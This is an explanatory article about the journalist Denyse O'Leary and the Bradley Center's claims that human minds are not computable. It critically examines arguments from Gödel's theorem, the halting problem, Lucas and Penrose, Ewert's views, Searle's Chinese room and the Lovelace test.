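# Denyse O'Leary and the argument that human minds are not computable

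## Denyse O'Leary, the Bradley Center and the claim that minds are not computable

Denyse O'Leary is a Canadian science journalist who writes for the intelligent design movement, whose members hold that an intelligent cause explains life and the universe better than unguided natural processes do. Since 2018 she has also written about artificial intelligence (AI), often to argue that computer programs will never become minds. Most of her case comes from engineers, programmers and philosophers in or near the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, a program of the Discovery Institute in Seattle. Their central claim is that some of what people do is not computable, meaning that no set of instructions, run on any computer for any length of time, would reproduce it.

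### Books, columns and articles

O'Leary wrote about religion and biology before she turned to AI. An older profile at 49th Shelf, a Canadian book site, describes her as a Toronto freelancer who covered faith and science for *Christianity Today*, *Faith Today* and *Christian Week*, and who also taught writing. She had published *By Design or by Chance* by 2004. In The Panda's Thumb's *Denyse O'Leary on the Meyer controversy* (2004), a critic who was reviewing the book disputed her account of a row over an intelligent design paper. Hachette Book Group's *Denyse O'Leary* page highlights *The Spiritual Brain*, a book she wrote with the neuroscientist Mario Beauregard that argues, according to its subtitle, for the existence of the soul.

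O'Leary returned to the soul in *The Immortal Mind* (2025), written with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor. They argue, according to Mind Matters' *Denyse O’Leary* page, that an immaterial and immortal soul best explains consciousness, free will and abstract thought. They cite patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated, near-death experiences, and terminal lucidity, the sudden return of clear awareness in some people shortly before death. If they are right, a computer lacks the thing that thinks, and showing this requires no theorem about algorithms. But someone could also accept that human thought is non-computable without believing in a soul. The two arguments are therefore independent, though O'Leary's readers often meet them together.

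On AI itself she was most compact in three columns for *Salvo*, a magazine on science, sex and society from a Christian publisher, the Fellowship of St. James:

- O'Leary (2018), in *AI Apprehension*, from the fall issue, treats the alarm about AI as a fashionable panic over machines that nobody knows how to build.
- Salvo's *It Comes Naturally*, from winter 2018, contains her argument that knowing something requires a self who knows it, which a computer does not have.
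- Salvo's *Big Artificial Brother*, which she had promised for the next issue after that, puts the real threat in the people who use AI for mass surveillance.

She is open about her sources. In the second column she offers "insights from ID [intelligent design] thinkers and sympathizers" and quotes Egnor, the programmer Brendan Dixon, the mathematician David Berlinski and William Dembski, one of the movement's leading theorists.

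Her signed articles at Mind Matters News, the Bradley Center's website, began in the same vein, with early titles including *Deep Learning won't solve AI* and *Could AI write novels?* By 2020 she was writing about the intelligence of dogs, cats, spiders and bacteria, and in 2021 she published *There Is No Escape From Human Exceptionalism*, which the site lists alongside articles on birds, crabs and Facebook. Judging by her author page, she later returned to AI in a few articles on chatbots and copyright. In spring 2025 she wrote about the soul, consciousness before birth, lucidity in the dying, cancel culture and the failings of the press. Of the seventeen articles listed from about the end of that year, three concern Neanderthals and none is chiefly about AI. The others cover near-death experiences, animal minds, rival theories of consciousness and public distrust of science.

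### The center and human exceptionalism

The Discovery Institute announced the Bradley Center in June 2018 and opened it in Seattle on 11 July. *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI* (Mind Matters, 2018) asks whether people are "unique creatures, bearing evidence of purpose in our making", or "meat-clad robots" produced by chance through unguided evolution. The center's director, Robert J. Marks, is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University and a former editor-in-chief of a leading journal on neural networks.

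In an interview, AI and Faith's *Talking with Robert Marks, Director of the Walter Bradley Center*, Marks said that the center's first money came from Dembski, who had gone into business. The center has since asked its readers for donations. Neither Marks nor the center's report on 2022, Mind Matters' *Non-Computable You*, mentions any other donor. Marks also recalled in the interview that he and Dembski had written some of the earliest peer-reviewed papers on intelligent design, and that Baylor had shut down a website of his about their work. Walter Bradley, the engineer after whom the founders named the center, co-wrote *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), which Dembski credits with laying out the barriers to life arising from chemistry alone.

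Mind Matters News is the center's public outlet. According to Mind Matters' *About* page, it covers the relationship between minds and machines from a standpoint that values "the unique capabilities of human beings". Marks hosts the podcast and O'Leary edits the written content. When the site started, Marks promised a "distinct Judeo-Christian perspective" in Mind Matters (2018) and argued that this would widen the discussion, since materialists rule out more than believers do. The mission statement in the Walter Bradley Center's *About the Center* is blunter. It affirms "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the belief that people differ from animals and machines in kind and not just in degree, and states that computers "are incapable of nonalgorithmic operations".

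Human exceptionalism links the campaign against Darwin to scepticism about AI. Intelligent design theorists treat intelligence as a cause in its own right, which matter and chance cannot replace. In *Launch of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a speech that Marks read out for him at the opening, Dembski praised Bradley for arguing that nature "gives evidence of intelligence not reducible to the motions and modifications of matter". A mind made of circuits and rules would be hard to reconcile with that view. The cases against Darwin and AI also share some mathematics. Dembski and Marks have long worked on what they call conservation of information, the idea that a search method succeeds only if someone has fitted it to its problem, and in the speech Dembski used it to argue against the hope of a universal problem-solving program.

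Not all supporters of intelligent design think that minds are non-computable. Winston Ewert, who wrote a book on "evolutionary informatics" with Marks and Dembski, takes the opposite view in ID the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits*. He suggests that human thinking is algorithmic and that people, like computers, have no method that can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. He believes that this is still a problem for materialism and neo-Darwinism.

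Marks told AI and Faith that human exceptionalism is "a given", because there are human attributes that AI will never duplicate. That makes it a conclusion, whereas in the mission statement it is a starting point. All this means that publication by the center is not an independent check on whether an argument works, though it doesn't refute the argument.

### What the terms mean

An **algorithm** is a finite list of exact steps that a person or machine can carry out mechanically. Long division is an algorithm, and a child who follows its steps correctly gets the right answer even without understanding why they work.

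A task is **computable** if some algorithm performs it correctly on every input. Putting names in alphabetical order is computable, because the same routine works for ten names or ten million. A task is non-computable if no algorithm can do this, and mathematicians have proved that such tasks exist. A program may still succeed on many cases of a non-computable task, because the definition only rules out succeeding on every input.

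A **Turing machine** is the mathematician Alan Turing's simple model of a computer, which he used to define what algorithms can do. It works like a clerk with a pencil, a long strip of squared paper and a card of rules. The clerk looks at one square at a time and finds on the card what to write there, which way to move and which rule to use next. The right card lets the clerk add up a shopping bill, and a longer one, with enough paper and time, lets the clerk work out anything that a laptop can.

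**Computationalism** is the view that the mind is, or works as, a computation. A computationalist will say that when someone spots a friend, the brain runs something like a program, and that recognising the friend consists in running it.

**Strong AI** is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind and would understand, not merely behave as if it did. A believer in strong AI holds that some program, perhaps one far more sophisticated than a phone app that translates menus, would actually know what soup is. **Artificial general intelligence** (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. An office assistant program would be a fair candidate if it could prepare a tax return, plan a school lesson, draft a contract and do most other desk work as well as competent people do, whether or not it felt or understood anything.

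Strong AI is a claim about having a mind, while AGI is about performance. A machine might do every office job without having an inner life, and for all anyone can prove, a machine might have a dim inner life and still do those jobs badly.

Writers at the Bradley Center do not always separate the question of what machines can do from the question of whether they have minds. In the launch speech, Dembski defined strong AI as the view that machines will catch up with human intelligence and eventually exceed it, which is a claim about performance. He also based his doubts on performance, saying that AI so far was a library of programs, each for one narrow problem, with no "master algorithm" to choose among them. That was a fair description of the chess and Go programs of the day, but a poor one of the general-purpose chatbots that came later. Introducing the website that same month, Marks quoted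 the computer scientist David Gelernter on Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov: "It can win at chess, but not because it wants to." Gelernter's remark denies that the machine has a mind, but it gives no reason to expect that machines will fall short at chess or anything else.

The claim that minds are not computable could bear on either question, depending on which part of the mind is said to be non-computable. If people reliably perform some task that no algorithm can perform, then no program will match them at it, which limits what AGI can do. If only subjective experience is non-computable, a program could still perform every task as well as people do.

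Because computability is a mathematical notion, only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is non-computable. *Will AI Succeed?* makes this point and adds that no such argument has won the general acceptance that Turing's results enjoy. The lack of a proof does not establish that the mind is computable, but the claim that AI will *never* do something needs a stronger argument than the claim that it has not done it yet.

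### From podcast to article

Many of the arguments begin in podcast interviews by Marks, which the website turns into articles. For example, a Mind Matters article dated 15 March 2021 gives part of his conversation with the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Chaitin explains that for any message there is a shortest program that produces it, but that in general nobody can find that program. He then credits Hector Zenil and his collaborators with approximations that a computer can work out, which shows that non-computable quantities can sometimes be approximated in practice.

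The site's staff added notes between Chaitin's answers. One quotes an obituary of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought that a computer could replicate the workings of the brain. The quotation is about how hard it is to teach a machine that one pulls a string and does not push it, and the note adds, "Still working on that." Links at the end lead to a piece on how Kurt Gödel "destroyed a popular form of atheism" and to a tutorial by Marks. According to the small print, the editors altered parts of the transcript for clarity, so anyone who wants Chaitin's exact words needs the recording. Ten days later, in Mind Matters' *The Chaitin Interview IV* (2021), the two men discussed whether creativity is non-computable.

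Mind Matters also covered Marks's book *Non-Computable You* (2022). Its *Qualia (as uncomputable)* page lists an article about a radio interview he gave on the book and another titled *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable*. Its *Briefs* include a notice of a university talk. In September 2023, the staff wrote in *Revisiting “Non-Computable You”* that regular readers had "probably heard us applaud and discuss" the book.

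The center's report on 2022 lists more than 40 media interviews for the book, over 800 articles on the site and over 2.3 million users, although the most popular article it mentions was about the Big Bang. The report quotes admirers including Chaitin, the podcast guest, and the philosopher J. P. Moreland, who wrote a biography of Walter Bradley with Marks and Dembski. Marks (2026) still offers a talk under the book's title and says that the physicist Roger Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* influenced him greatly. A reader who sees the claim in an interview, an article, a brief and a lecture may think several experts hold it, even though the source is often the same expert each time.

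It is harder to say who writes the articles. The Chaitin piece carries the byline "News", and its author profile names nobody. Mind Matters' *News* is a separate author account from O'Leary's, but some of its articles are close to her theme. One, on fruit flies, has a subtitle about "non-computable" things that no one can program a computer to think. O'Leary may have written some of these articles. She edited the written site, and a critic recalls in The Panda's Thumb's *Uncommon Descent is dead (or maybe undead)* (2023) that she posted as "News" at Uncommon Descent, a blog that Dembski founded. But that was a different site, and several people can share a house byline. Because the available evidence does not settle the question, the "News" and unsigned articles are best credited to Mind Matters News alone.

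The evidence that O'Leary wrote the *Salvo* columns is stronger. Her name is missing from the author's note under the online version of *AI Apprehension*, which begins "is a Canadian journalist", but a copy on Marks's website has her byline, and in the column she announces the next two as her own.

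## The argument from Gödel's theorem and the halting problem

O'Leary makes the mathematical part of her case in two sentences of her Salvo column *AI Apprehension*. She cites Marks as saying that Gödel's theorem shows "some things are outside the laws of mathematics", and adds that in any event they are not computable. She does not name these things or explain why people should be able to do them if computers can't.

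### What Gödel and Turing proved

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine can check whether any proof is correct. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that in any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, some arithmetical statement can be neither proved nor refuted.

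Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about whole numbers. For a system F he could then construct an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "F has no proof of G". Suppose F did prove G. Checking a proof is mechanical, and F contains enough arithmetic to carry out the check, so F would also prove that G has a proof. That is the opposite of G, and F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true. (A slightly more elaborate sentence is one that F cannot refute either.)

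All of this lies within mathematics. G is a statement about whole numbers, and a stronger system can prove it. One such system is F with G added as an axiom, although that system has a Gödel sentence of its own. Marks's point, as O'Leary reports it, would be right if it were that no single system of axioms can prove every truth. A single sentence such as G is also computable, since a program that prints "true" correctly answers whether G is true. Only tasks with infinitely many inputs can be non-computable.

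The standard example is the halting problem, the task of deciding, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Turing's result that no algorithm does this in every case has a short proof:

1. Suppose that someone has written a program H that always gets it right. Given a program P and an input, H finishes its work and outputs either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program P, D first runs H to find out what P does when its input is its own text.
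3. D then does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong in both cases.
5. This contradicts the first step, so no such H exists.

The two results are closely related. The claim that a program stops on a given input can be translated into a statement of arithmetic. If some formal system proved only truths and settled every statement of this kind, a computer could solve the halting problem by searching through the system's proofs for the answer.

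### The premise about people

Neither proof mentions people, so a conclusion about minds needs the further premise that people can do what no machine can. Mind Matters stated such a premise in its introduction to an extract that Ewert published as *Programmer* (2024): "No computer knows when another computer will halt, though humans do." Both claims are false. A simple program can tell that a program that prints one word will halt, and there are many programs that people can't tell will halt or not.

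Ewert gives an example in Mind Matters' *Dr. Winston Ewert* (2025). According to Goldbach's conjecture, every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 88 is the sum of 17 and 71. Suppose a program starts at 4, tries every pair of smaller primes, moves on to the next even number if some pair works, and stops if none does. The program stops only if the conjecture is false. Anyone who could tell whether it stops would have settled the conjecture, which nobody had done when Ewert gave the interview in February 2025. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program never stops, but it would not give people a method for telling whether every other program stops.

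The philosopher J. R. Lucas, who made the best-known argument of this type, accepted that the halting problem alone does not separate minds from machines. In a 1990 talk, printed as *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), he explained why he had not used Turing's theorem, although it is easier to prove and applies directly to computers. The theorem shows that even an idealised computer cannot do some things, but Lucas said it is not so obvious that "what the computer could not do, the mind ...".

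### Lucas, Penrose and the question of consistency

Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem filled this gap, because anyone who follows the proof can see that G is true. He set the argument up as a contest in which someone who believes that minds are machines must name a machine that represents, say, Lucas's mind. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce correspond to the theorems of some formal system F. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G. Lucas can see that G is true, so he is not that machine.

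Lucas claimed only to be different from each machine put forward, not better than every machine. If his opponent adds G to the machine, the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. The opponent can even add a routine that generates Gödel sentences without end, but Lucas will then produce the Gödel sentence of the machine with that routine. The contest continues through the transfinite ordinals, numbers that extend counting past infinity, and no program can name all of them. Douglas Hofstadter concluded that people might run out of names too. Lucas replied that this assumes people share the limits of machines, which is the point in dispute. He said that people invent new names by ingenuity, but his argument requires that this ingenuity never fail, which is also in dispute.

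Penrose's version starts from Turing's theorem and concerns the whole community of mathematicians. Lucas explained in *The Gödelian Argument* (2003) that Penrose is a materialist who wants a new, non-algorithmic physics to account for the mind, whereas Lucas himself wanted to keep the explanation of rational action separate from physics.

Hilary Putnam raised the main objection to Lucas's argument in a conversation with him in a Princeton bar. Gödel's proof shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. Concluding that G is true also requires knowing that F is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent F of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the person is ahead of the machine only if they do know that F is consistent.

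Sometimes people do know that a system is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, using a principle from outside those axioms. But a second program that has this principle can give the same proof, and *Will AI Succeed?* points out that one computer may be able to establish the Gödel sentence of another. Moreover, the F in Lucas's argument is supposed to contain all the arithmetic that a particular person could ever establish. Any principle that the person might use to show that F is consistent would already be in F, so the person could not rely on an outside principle as Gentzen did.

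Lucas answered that his opponent must guarantee that the machine is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including 0 = 1, so it is useless as a model of a mind, which is selective about what it asserts. If the opponent gives the guarantee, Lucas has the premise he needs. He could also ask whether the machine will prove its Gödel sentence. If it will, it is inconsistent. If it won't, there is something it cannot prove, so it is consistent and the sentence is true.

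This works against an opponent who knows the answers, but it gives the person a fact that the machine lacks. If the machine were given the same fact as an axiom, it could derive G too. Lucas would call that a different machine, but by that standard the person has also changed by learning the fact. The opponent also may not know the answers. Paul Benacerraf suggested that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Lucas called that position vacuous and untenable. It is unsatisfying, but being unable to identify the machine is not evidence that there isn't one.

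People also contradict themselves, and an accurate model of a person might do the same. Turing suggested in 1951 that mathematicians could not find entirely new methods without sometimes making mistakes. Lucas thought that a plausible model would still need a stable core of logic and arithmetic. But he conceded that the Gödelian argument "can avail us nothing" against a machine whose inconsistency takes a very long time to surface. For that case, he argued instead that if all minds are ultimately inconsistent, nobody can make a rational case for anything, including the claim that minds are machines.

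Penrose complained in 1990 that his critics had missed the point, blamed himself for not explaining it better, and answered some of them in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His appeal to the whole mathematical community deals with individuals' mistakes, but somebody still has to know that the community's methods are consistent. Gottlob Frege's system, for example, seemed sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. According to *Will AI Succeed?*, most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong.

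Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion. In a lecture on 26 December 1951, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind could ever settle. Lucas is confident that Gödel rejected the second option, but that was Gödel's opinion about mathematics, and his theorem does not rule out either option.

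### A theorem about trusted systems

One recent result gets something rigorous out of the same idea by making knowledge of the machine's reliability an explicit assumption. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the computer science conference FORC 2026, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define the properties as follows:

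- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- It is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate, whether or not they have good reason to.
- It is human-level if it has at least some chance of solving every single problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Suppose a system A examines programs and certifies some of them as always stopping. Let K be a program whose input is a program P and a supposed record of A certifying P. If the record is not genuine, K stops at once. If it is genuine, K runs P on that same input and then outputs something different from P's output. If A is accurate, every program it certifies stops, so K always stops. But A can never certify K, because someone could then give K its own text and the record of that certification, and K's output would have to differ from itself. People who trust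 A can therefore prove that K always stops, even though A cannot certify it.

Their advantage comes from assuming that A is accurate. If A makes mistakes, the same reasoning may lead them to a false conclusion about K. Under the theorem, a system also counts as below human level if it fails on one specially built problem, however much else it can do. People have similar blind spots. An old retort to Lucas is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone but Lucas can consistently assert. Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every possible AI system, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

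### Marks and Holloway against Ewert

The Bradley Center's later material mostly leaves out the question of consistency. In May 2025 Marks and Eric Holloway, another critic of computationalism, discussed Gödel on the center's podcast. Mind Matters' *Why the Human Mind Is Not and Cannot Be a Meat Computer* summarises the argument: any formal system contains true statements it cannot prove, and human minds must exceed algorithmic systems because they "can comprehend such truths".

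The first step is too broad, since the theorem applies only to consistent systems with enough arithmetic, and some weaker systems are complete. The second step depends on what "comprehend" means. Anyone who has learned what a prime is can comprehend Goldbach's conjecture without knowing whether it is true. To outdo the machine, a person has to know that its Gödel sentence is true, so Putnam's objection, which the article does not mention, applies here too. According to the article, Holloway also took the human grasp of infinity as a sign that part of the mind is non-computational. But mathematicians reason about infinity in finite proofs, which a computer can check.

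Ewert, who studied under Marks at Baylor, rejects the argument at its root. He agrees with Marks that conscious experience is not a computation, and says the case is best there. On problem-solving, which he takes to be algorithmic, he told the podcast in Mind Matters that he parts ways "probably with many of the other people in that volume", meaning *Minding the Brain*, the 2023 Discovery Institute book in which his chapter appeared. Critics of AI, he said, tend to compare people with the algorithms that exist now, when they should be asking about every algorithm that could exist. (He still took it for granted that people were far better than programs at finding proofs, which was before AI systems proved some famous conjectures in 2026.)

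Ewert's evidence is that people have the kind of limits one would expect from an algorithm. He calls them only "partial halting detectors", and they have stalled on the busy beaver game, in which players look for the largest number that a program of a given length can describe. They know the answers for very short programs, but beyond a certain length there are too many programs to check. This is consistent with his view but does not prove it, because a non-algorithmic mind with limited time would also get stuck.

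Mind Matters blurred the disagreement in *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind*, which describes Ewert as arguing that human cognition is computational but "cannot be reduced to mere algorithms" in the way some materialists suggest. In the interview, he said that problem-solving could be modelled as a computer running an algorithm, and his objection to materialism concerned only where that algorithm came from.

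Ewert shares his colleagues' conclusion about machines, but his argument for it is original, as he says. He argues that nearly any intellectual question can be turned into a question about whether some program stops, so being intelligent means being good at detecting halting. Turing's proof shows that no halting detector can handle every program built from that detector. Ewert infers that a detector can confirm the correctness only of weaker detectors, and that an algorithm can therefore construct only a less sophisticated algorithm. It would follow that people will never build an AI that matches them, that no AI will design a better AI, and that unguided evolution cannot have produced the human mind. To avoid an endless series of cleverer designers, he proposes a non-computational intelligence "for whom the halting problem is no obstacle".

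Goldbach's conjecture translates well into a halting question because a single counterexample would disprove it. The translation is less natural for a claim such as "there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart", which no single counterexample could refute. The serious problem is the argument's step from confirming to constructing. A very short program can print every possible program one after another, so it will eventually construct algorithms far more sophisticated than itself, although it can't identify which ones they are.

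Ewert's own remarks also count against the step. He says in the same interview that one can always extend a halting detector by adding another pattern for it to recognise. Suppose that a detector never gives a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever without answering. The contrarian program D, built from this detector and given its own text, will run forever, and the detector will never give an answer. A simple routine can write a new detector that gives the right answer for this case and otherwise behaves like the old one. An algorithm can therefore produce a more powerful detector from an existing one.

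In ID the Future's broadcast, Ewert says that whoever builds a better intelligence must know that the addition is correct, and that anyone who can judge this is already that intelligent. In the case of D, though, the builder only needs to know that the old detector never errs. More generally, builders do not need a proof that their product is correct. They can make many versions, test them and keep the best, which is how programmers end up with chess programs that beat them. Ewert does have a point about guarantees, since a test may miss errors and an AI could not rely on one general method to verify every successor it might design. But this does not prevent the successor from being better.

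Marks's and Ewert's arguments don't count as two independent reasons for the same conclusion, because Marks's depends on human problem-solving going beyond algorithms, while Ewert treats it as an algorithm. Ewert's argument at least yields a prediction, that AI will keep getting closer to human ability without reaching it, and he agreed that a runaway series of self-improving machines would refute him.

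### A proof that the universe is not a simulation

O'Leary returned to Gödel in November 2025 in a signed Mind Matters article about physics, *Physicists* (2025), under the headline claim that mathematics shows the universe can't be a simulation. She concludes, "We are real and Skynet isn't." She relies largely on a report in *Science Alert* and a University of British Columbia press release about *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025). She enjoys that one of the physicists, Lawrence Krauss, is an opponent of intelligent design.

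The paper rests on Gödel's theorem and related theorems by Alfred Tarski and Gregory Chaitin. It applies Lucas and Penrose's reasoning about minds to physics. Faizal and colleagues treat a theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, which must then leave some truths unproved. They add a second, non-algorithmic layer containing a truth predicate, which marks statements as true and which "by construction" no formal procedure can verify. A computer could run at most the first layer. They argue that the universe is the product of both layers, so no computer could simulate it.

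The theorems support the claim that the formal theory is incomplete, but they do not show that nature contains the second layer, which the conclusion requires. In *Provability vs. Execution*, a reply written as a personal research project, Redden (2025) objects that incompleteness limits what people can know about a system, not what the system can do. He gives the example of John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. A laptop can run it step by step, even though no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. A universe could likewise run by computable rules even if no algorithm could answer every question about its future. Redden argues that ruling this out would require showing that the laws of nature use processes no Turing machine could carry out.

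Smith and Stocks (2026) grant the paper "considerable formal sophistication", but their negative verdict is clear from their title, *The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism*. Khan (2026) calls the work important in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, a more favourable letter in the journal that published the paper.

O'Leary mentions no objections, though some of these replies came out after her article. She also gets the paper's main idea wrong. Under the headline, she writes that the physicists believe "pure information underlies the universe", and she argues from this that there is no longer any point in denying that consciousness is real. The press release does describe information as the deeper layer, but in the paper Faizal and colleagues conclude that information may not be enough either, and that a complete theory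 needs a description "expressed not in terms of information but in terms of" non-algorithmic understanding.

Even a sound proof that some feature of the whole universe is non-computable would not show that minds are, because a computer might still be able to simulate a small part of the universe, such as a brain. O'Leary would need a separate argument that human thought involves the non-computable part of nature, and the article doesn't give one.

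## The arguments from creativity, understanding and informed guessing

Most of the Bradley Center's readers meet the claim that minds are not computable through everyday examples and not through Gödel. Marks gathered many of them in *Non-Computable You* (2022), where his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers can only run algorithms.
2. Creativity, understanding and qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of a lemon) are not algorithmic.
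3. Therefore no computer will ever have them.

The first premise is true of the computers people use. A program may include random steps, as Marks allows, and a program that learns from data does so by following an algorithm. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise.

### Lemons and the Chinese room

Marks points out that nobody can fully convey the experience of biting into a lemon to a man born without taste or smell, although the man can learn all about the chemicals and the mechanics of the bite. He concludes that if you can't formulate an algorithm that explains the experience, you can't write software that duplicates it. In *Cannot Compute* (Salvo, spring 2023), he uses an orange instead and states the inference explicitly: "If the true experience can't be explained, it is nonalgorithmic and therefore noncomputable."

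That doesn't follow. A computationalist expects an experience to come from running the right program, not from hearing a description of it. The man in the example only hears a description, so he wouldn't experience the taste whether or not tasting is a computation.

Turing's definition doesn't fit the example either, because it is about tasks with correct answers, and the taste of a lemon is not an answer to anything. *Why Can't "Being" Be Computed?* (Gelernter, 2015) uses "computable" in a looser sense, in which french fries are not computable because no computer can produce them as a result. That is true, but it has nothing to do with the halting problem. It also leaves a gap in Marks's argument, because computers have properties that algorithms lack, such as the warmth of a running laptop. If experience were like warmth, a property a machine has because of what goes on inside it, the argument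 would not rule it out.

Marks gives examples of tasks that mathematicians have proved non-computable in Turing's sense: the halting problem, telling whether any given program will ever print the number 3, and finding out how far any given file can be compressed. People have no general method for these tasks either. He then adds creativity, sentience and understanding to the list, but he has no proof that they are non-computable, so the second premise is an assumption.

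Marks takes his argument about understanding from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room with cabinets full of Chinese text, which he can't read. Someone passes in a question in Chinese. Searle finds the card that matches it, copies out the answer on the card and passes it back, and people outside think he is fluent. Marks calls Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, a "humongous Chinese room". Critics have long replied that Searle is only part of the system and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, and no theorem settles the dispute. But Searle's story gives no reason to expect machines to perform worse than people, because the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker would.

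Marks does make a claim about performance when he writes that creativity "is by definition non-algorithmic, so AI superintelligence is unachievable". But a definition can't limit what a machine will produce. If a program came up with a better theory of gravity, the program would be uncreative by this definition, but physicists would still have the theory.

Marks also offers stories about flashes of genius as evidence. Carl Friedrich Gauss solved a hard problem "like a sudden flash of lightning" and could not say how. Paul McCartney woke up with the tune of "Yesterday" in his head and spent about a month asking people in the music business whether they had heard it before. These stories show that people often can't observe where their ideas come from. They can't observe how they recognise a face either, and Marks counts face recognition among the things that computers can do.

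### The Lovelace test

Marks thinks creativity can be tested, but not with the Turing test, because programmers can cheat. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner, and a program passes if the judge takes it for a person. The chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges by posing as a Ukrainian teenager, which excused its poor English and silly answers.

He prefers the Lovelace test, which Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci named after Ada Lovelace in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the computer planned in her day could not originate anything. A program passes the test if its designer cannot account for how it produced its output. Goostman would fail, since its programmers knew exactly how its tricks worked.

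Neural networks make the test hard to apply. Their designers write a training procedure that adjusts a vast number of numerical settings, and the designers often can't explain why the finished network gave one answer and not another. If "account for" means giving that kind of explanation, ordinary chatbots regularly pass. If it only means that someone could in principle work through the whole calculation with pencil and paper, as Marks suggests, no program can pass.

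Selmer Bringsjord raised this problem himself on the center's podcast, in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020). He conceded that these systems are black boxes and so meet one of his criteria. But he argued that what they learn is simple, because people know exactly what it means to stay in a lane or play perfect Go, even if they can't follow how a machine does it. He said a good novel would be different because nobody has an algorithm for writing one. This reply is fair for lane-keeping, but it doesn't work for a chatbot that can explain a poem or draft a contract, since nobody can write down a simple rule for doing those things well.

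Marks instead replies that a surprising result is not creative if the program was doing what its programmers built it to do. He and a colleague once had a computer search for rules that would keep a simulated swarm of "dweebs" alive as long as possible while "bullies" hunted them. To their surprise, one dweeb at a time led all the bullies in circles while the others huddled in a corner. Marks says this fails the test because the computer was searching for good strategies, as instructed. He says the dweebs would have passed by killing a bully, but that this will never happen because the code gave them no way to do it. On this version of the test, a program has to do something that its code makes impossible. No program could pass, so the failure of every program so far is not evidence of anything.

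Elsewhere Marks, the test's leading promoter, sets a standard that a machine could meet. He says AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, would have passed if it had also beaten all comers at Parcheesi without further programming. But when he suggested checkers in the 2020 interview, Bringsjord, who invented the test, answered that this would be mere problem-solving and not "genuine origination".

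In December 2022 Marks tried the test on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Mind Matters' *Did the GPT3 Chatbot Pass the Lovelace Creativity Test?* reports that GPT-3 gave 22 as the answer to 1111 × 2. For 3*x* + 234 = 567, it gave first 123 and then 135, when the answer is 111. Marks concluded that GPT-3 had failed the test. He expected that later systems could learn to solve such problems, but said that the creativity would then belong to the people who trained them. Correct answers would therefore not count in the machine's favour.

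### Chaitin's paradox and the headline

Marks was more tentative when he asked Chaitin about this in March 2021. He described Penrose's view that creativity is non-computable and asked whether Chaitin agreed, "Or do we know yet?" Chaitin replied that creativity is paradoxical because it is what people don't yet know how to do. Once someone writes a program for it, the result seems mechanical and "the frontier between what's creative and what isn't" moves forward a little. He thought there might one day be a mathematical theory of creativity with theorems about it but no recipe for it, much as he can prove that most numbers are random but can't give an example he is certain of.

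The article based on this conversation was headlined *Why Human Creativity Is Not Computable*, but neither man had shown that. Chaitin's paradox is about when people are willing to use the word "creative", and it would still apply if every human idea came from an undiscovered algorithm. Chaitin said that creativity looked like "a hard thing to program", and he called his toy model of evolution a first step towards a theory of it. In June 2022, Mind Matters' *Computer Prof*, an article promoting Marks's book, described the paradox as "a hard limit on what computers can do". Both articles carry the byline "Mind Matters News" and neither names O'Leary, so she can't be held responsible for the headline.

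### New information and human language

O'Leary makes a related claim under her own name in her first Salvo column, where she writes that nothing suggests that algorithms alone can be creative or generate "large amounts of new information". Intelligent design theorists argue similarly about evolution. They say that natural selection works mechanically, so the information in living things must have come from a mind. Dembski's 2002 book on the subject, *No Free Lunch*, is named after theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

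As a small example of these theorems, suppose that each of two boxes may or may not contain a prize, which makes four possible arrangements. Someone who opens the left box first finds a prize at once in two of the four, and so does someone who opens the right box first. Wolpert and Macready proved more generally that all search methods that never look in the same place twice do equally well when averaged over every possible arrangement.

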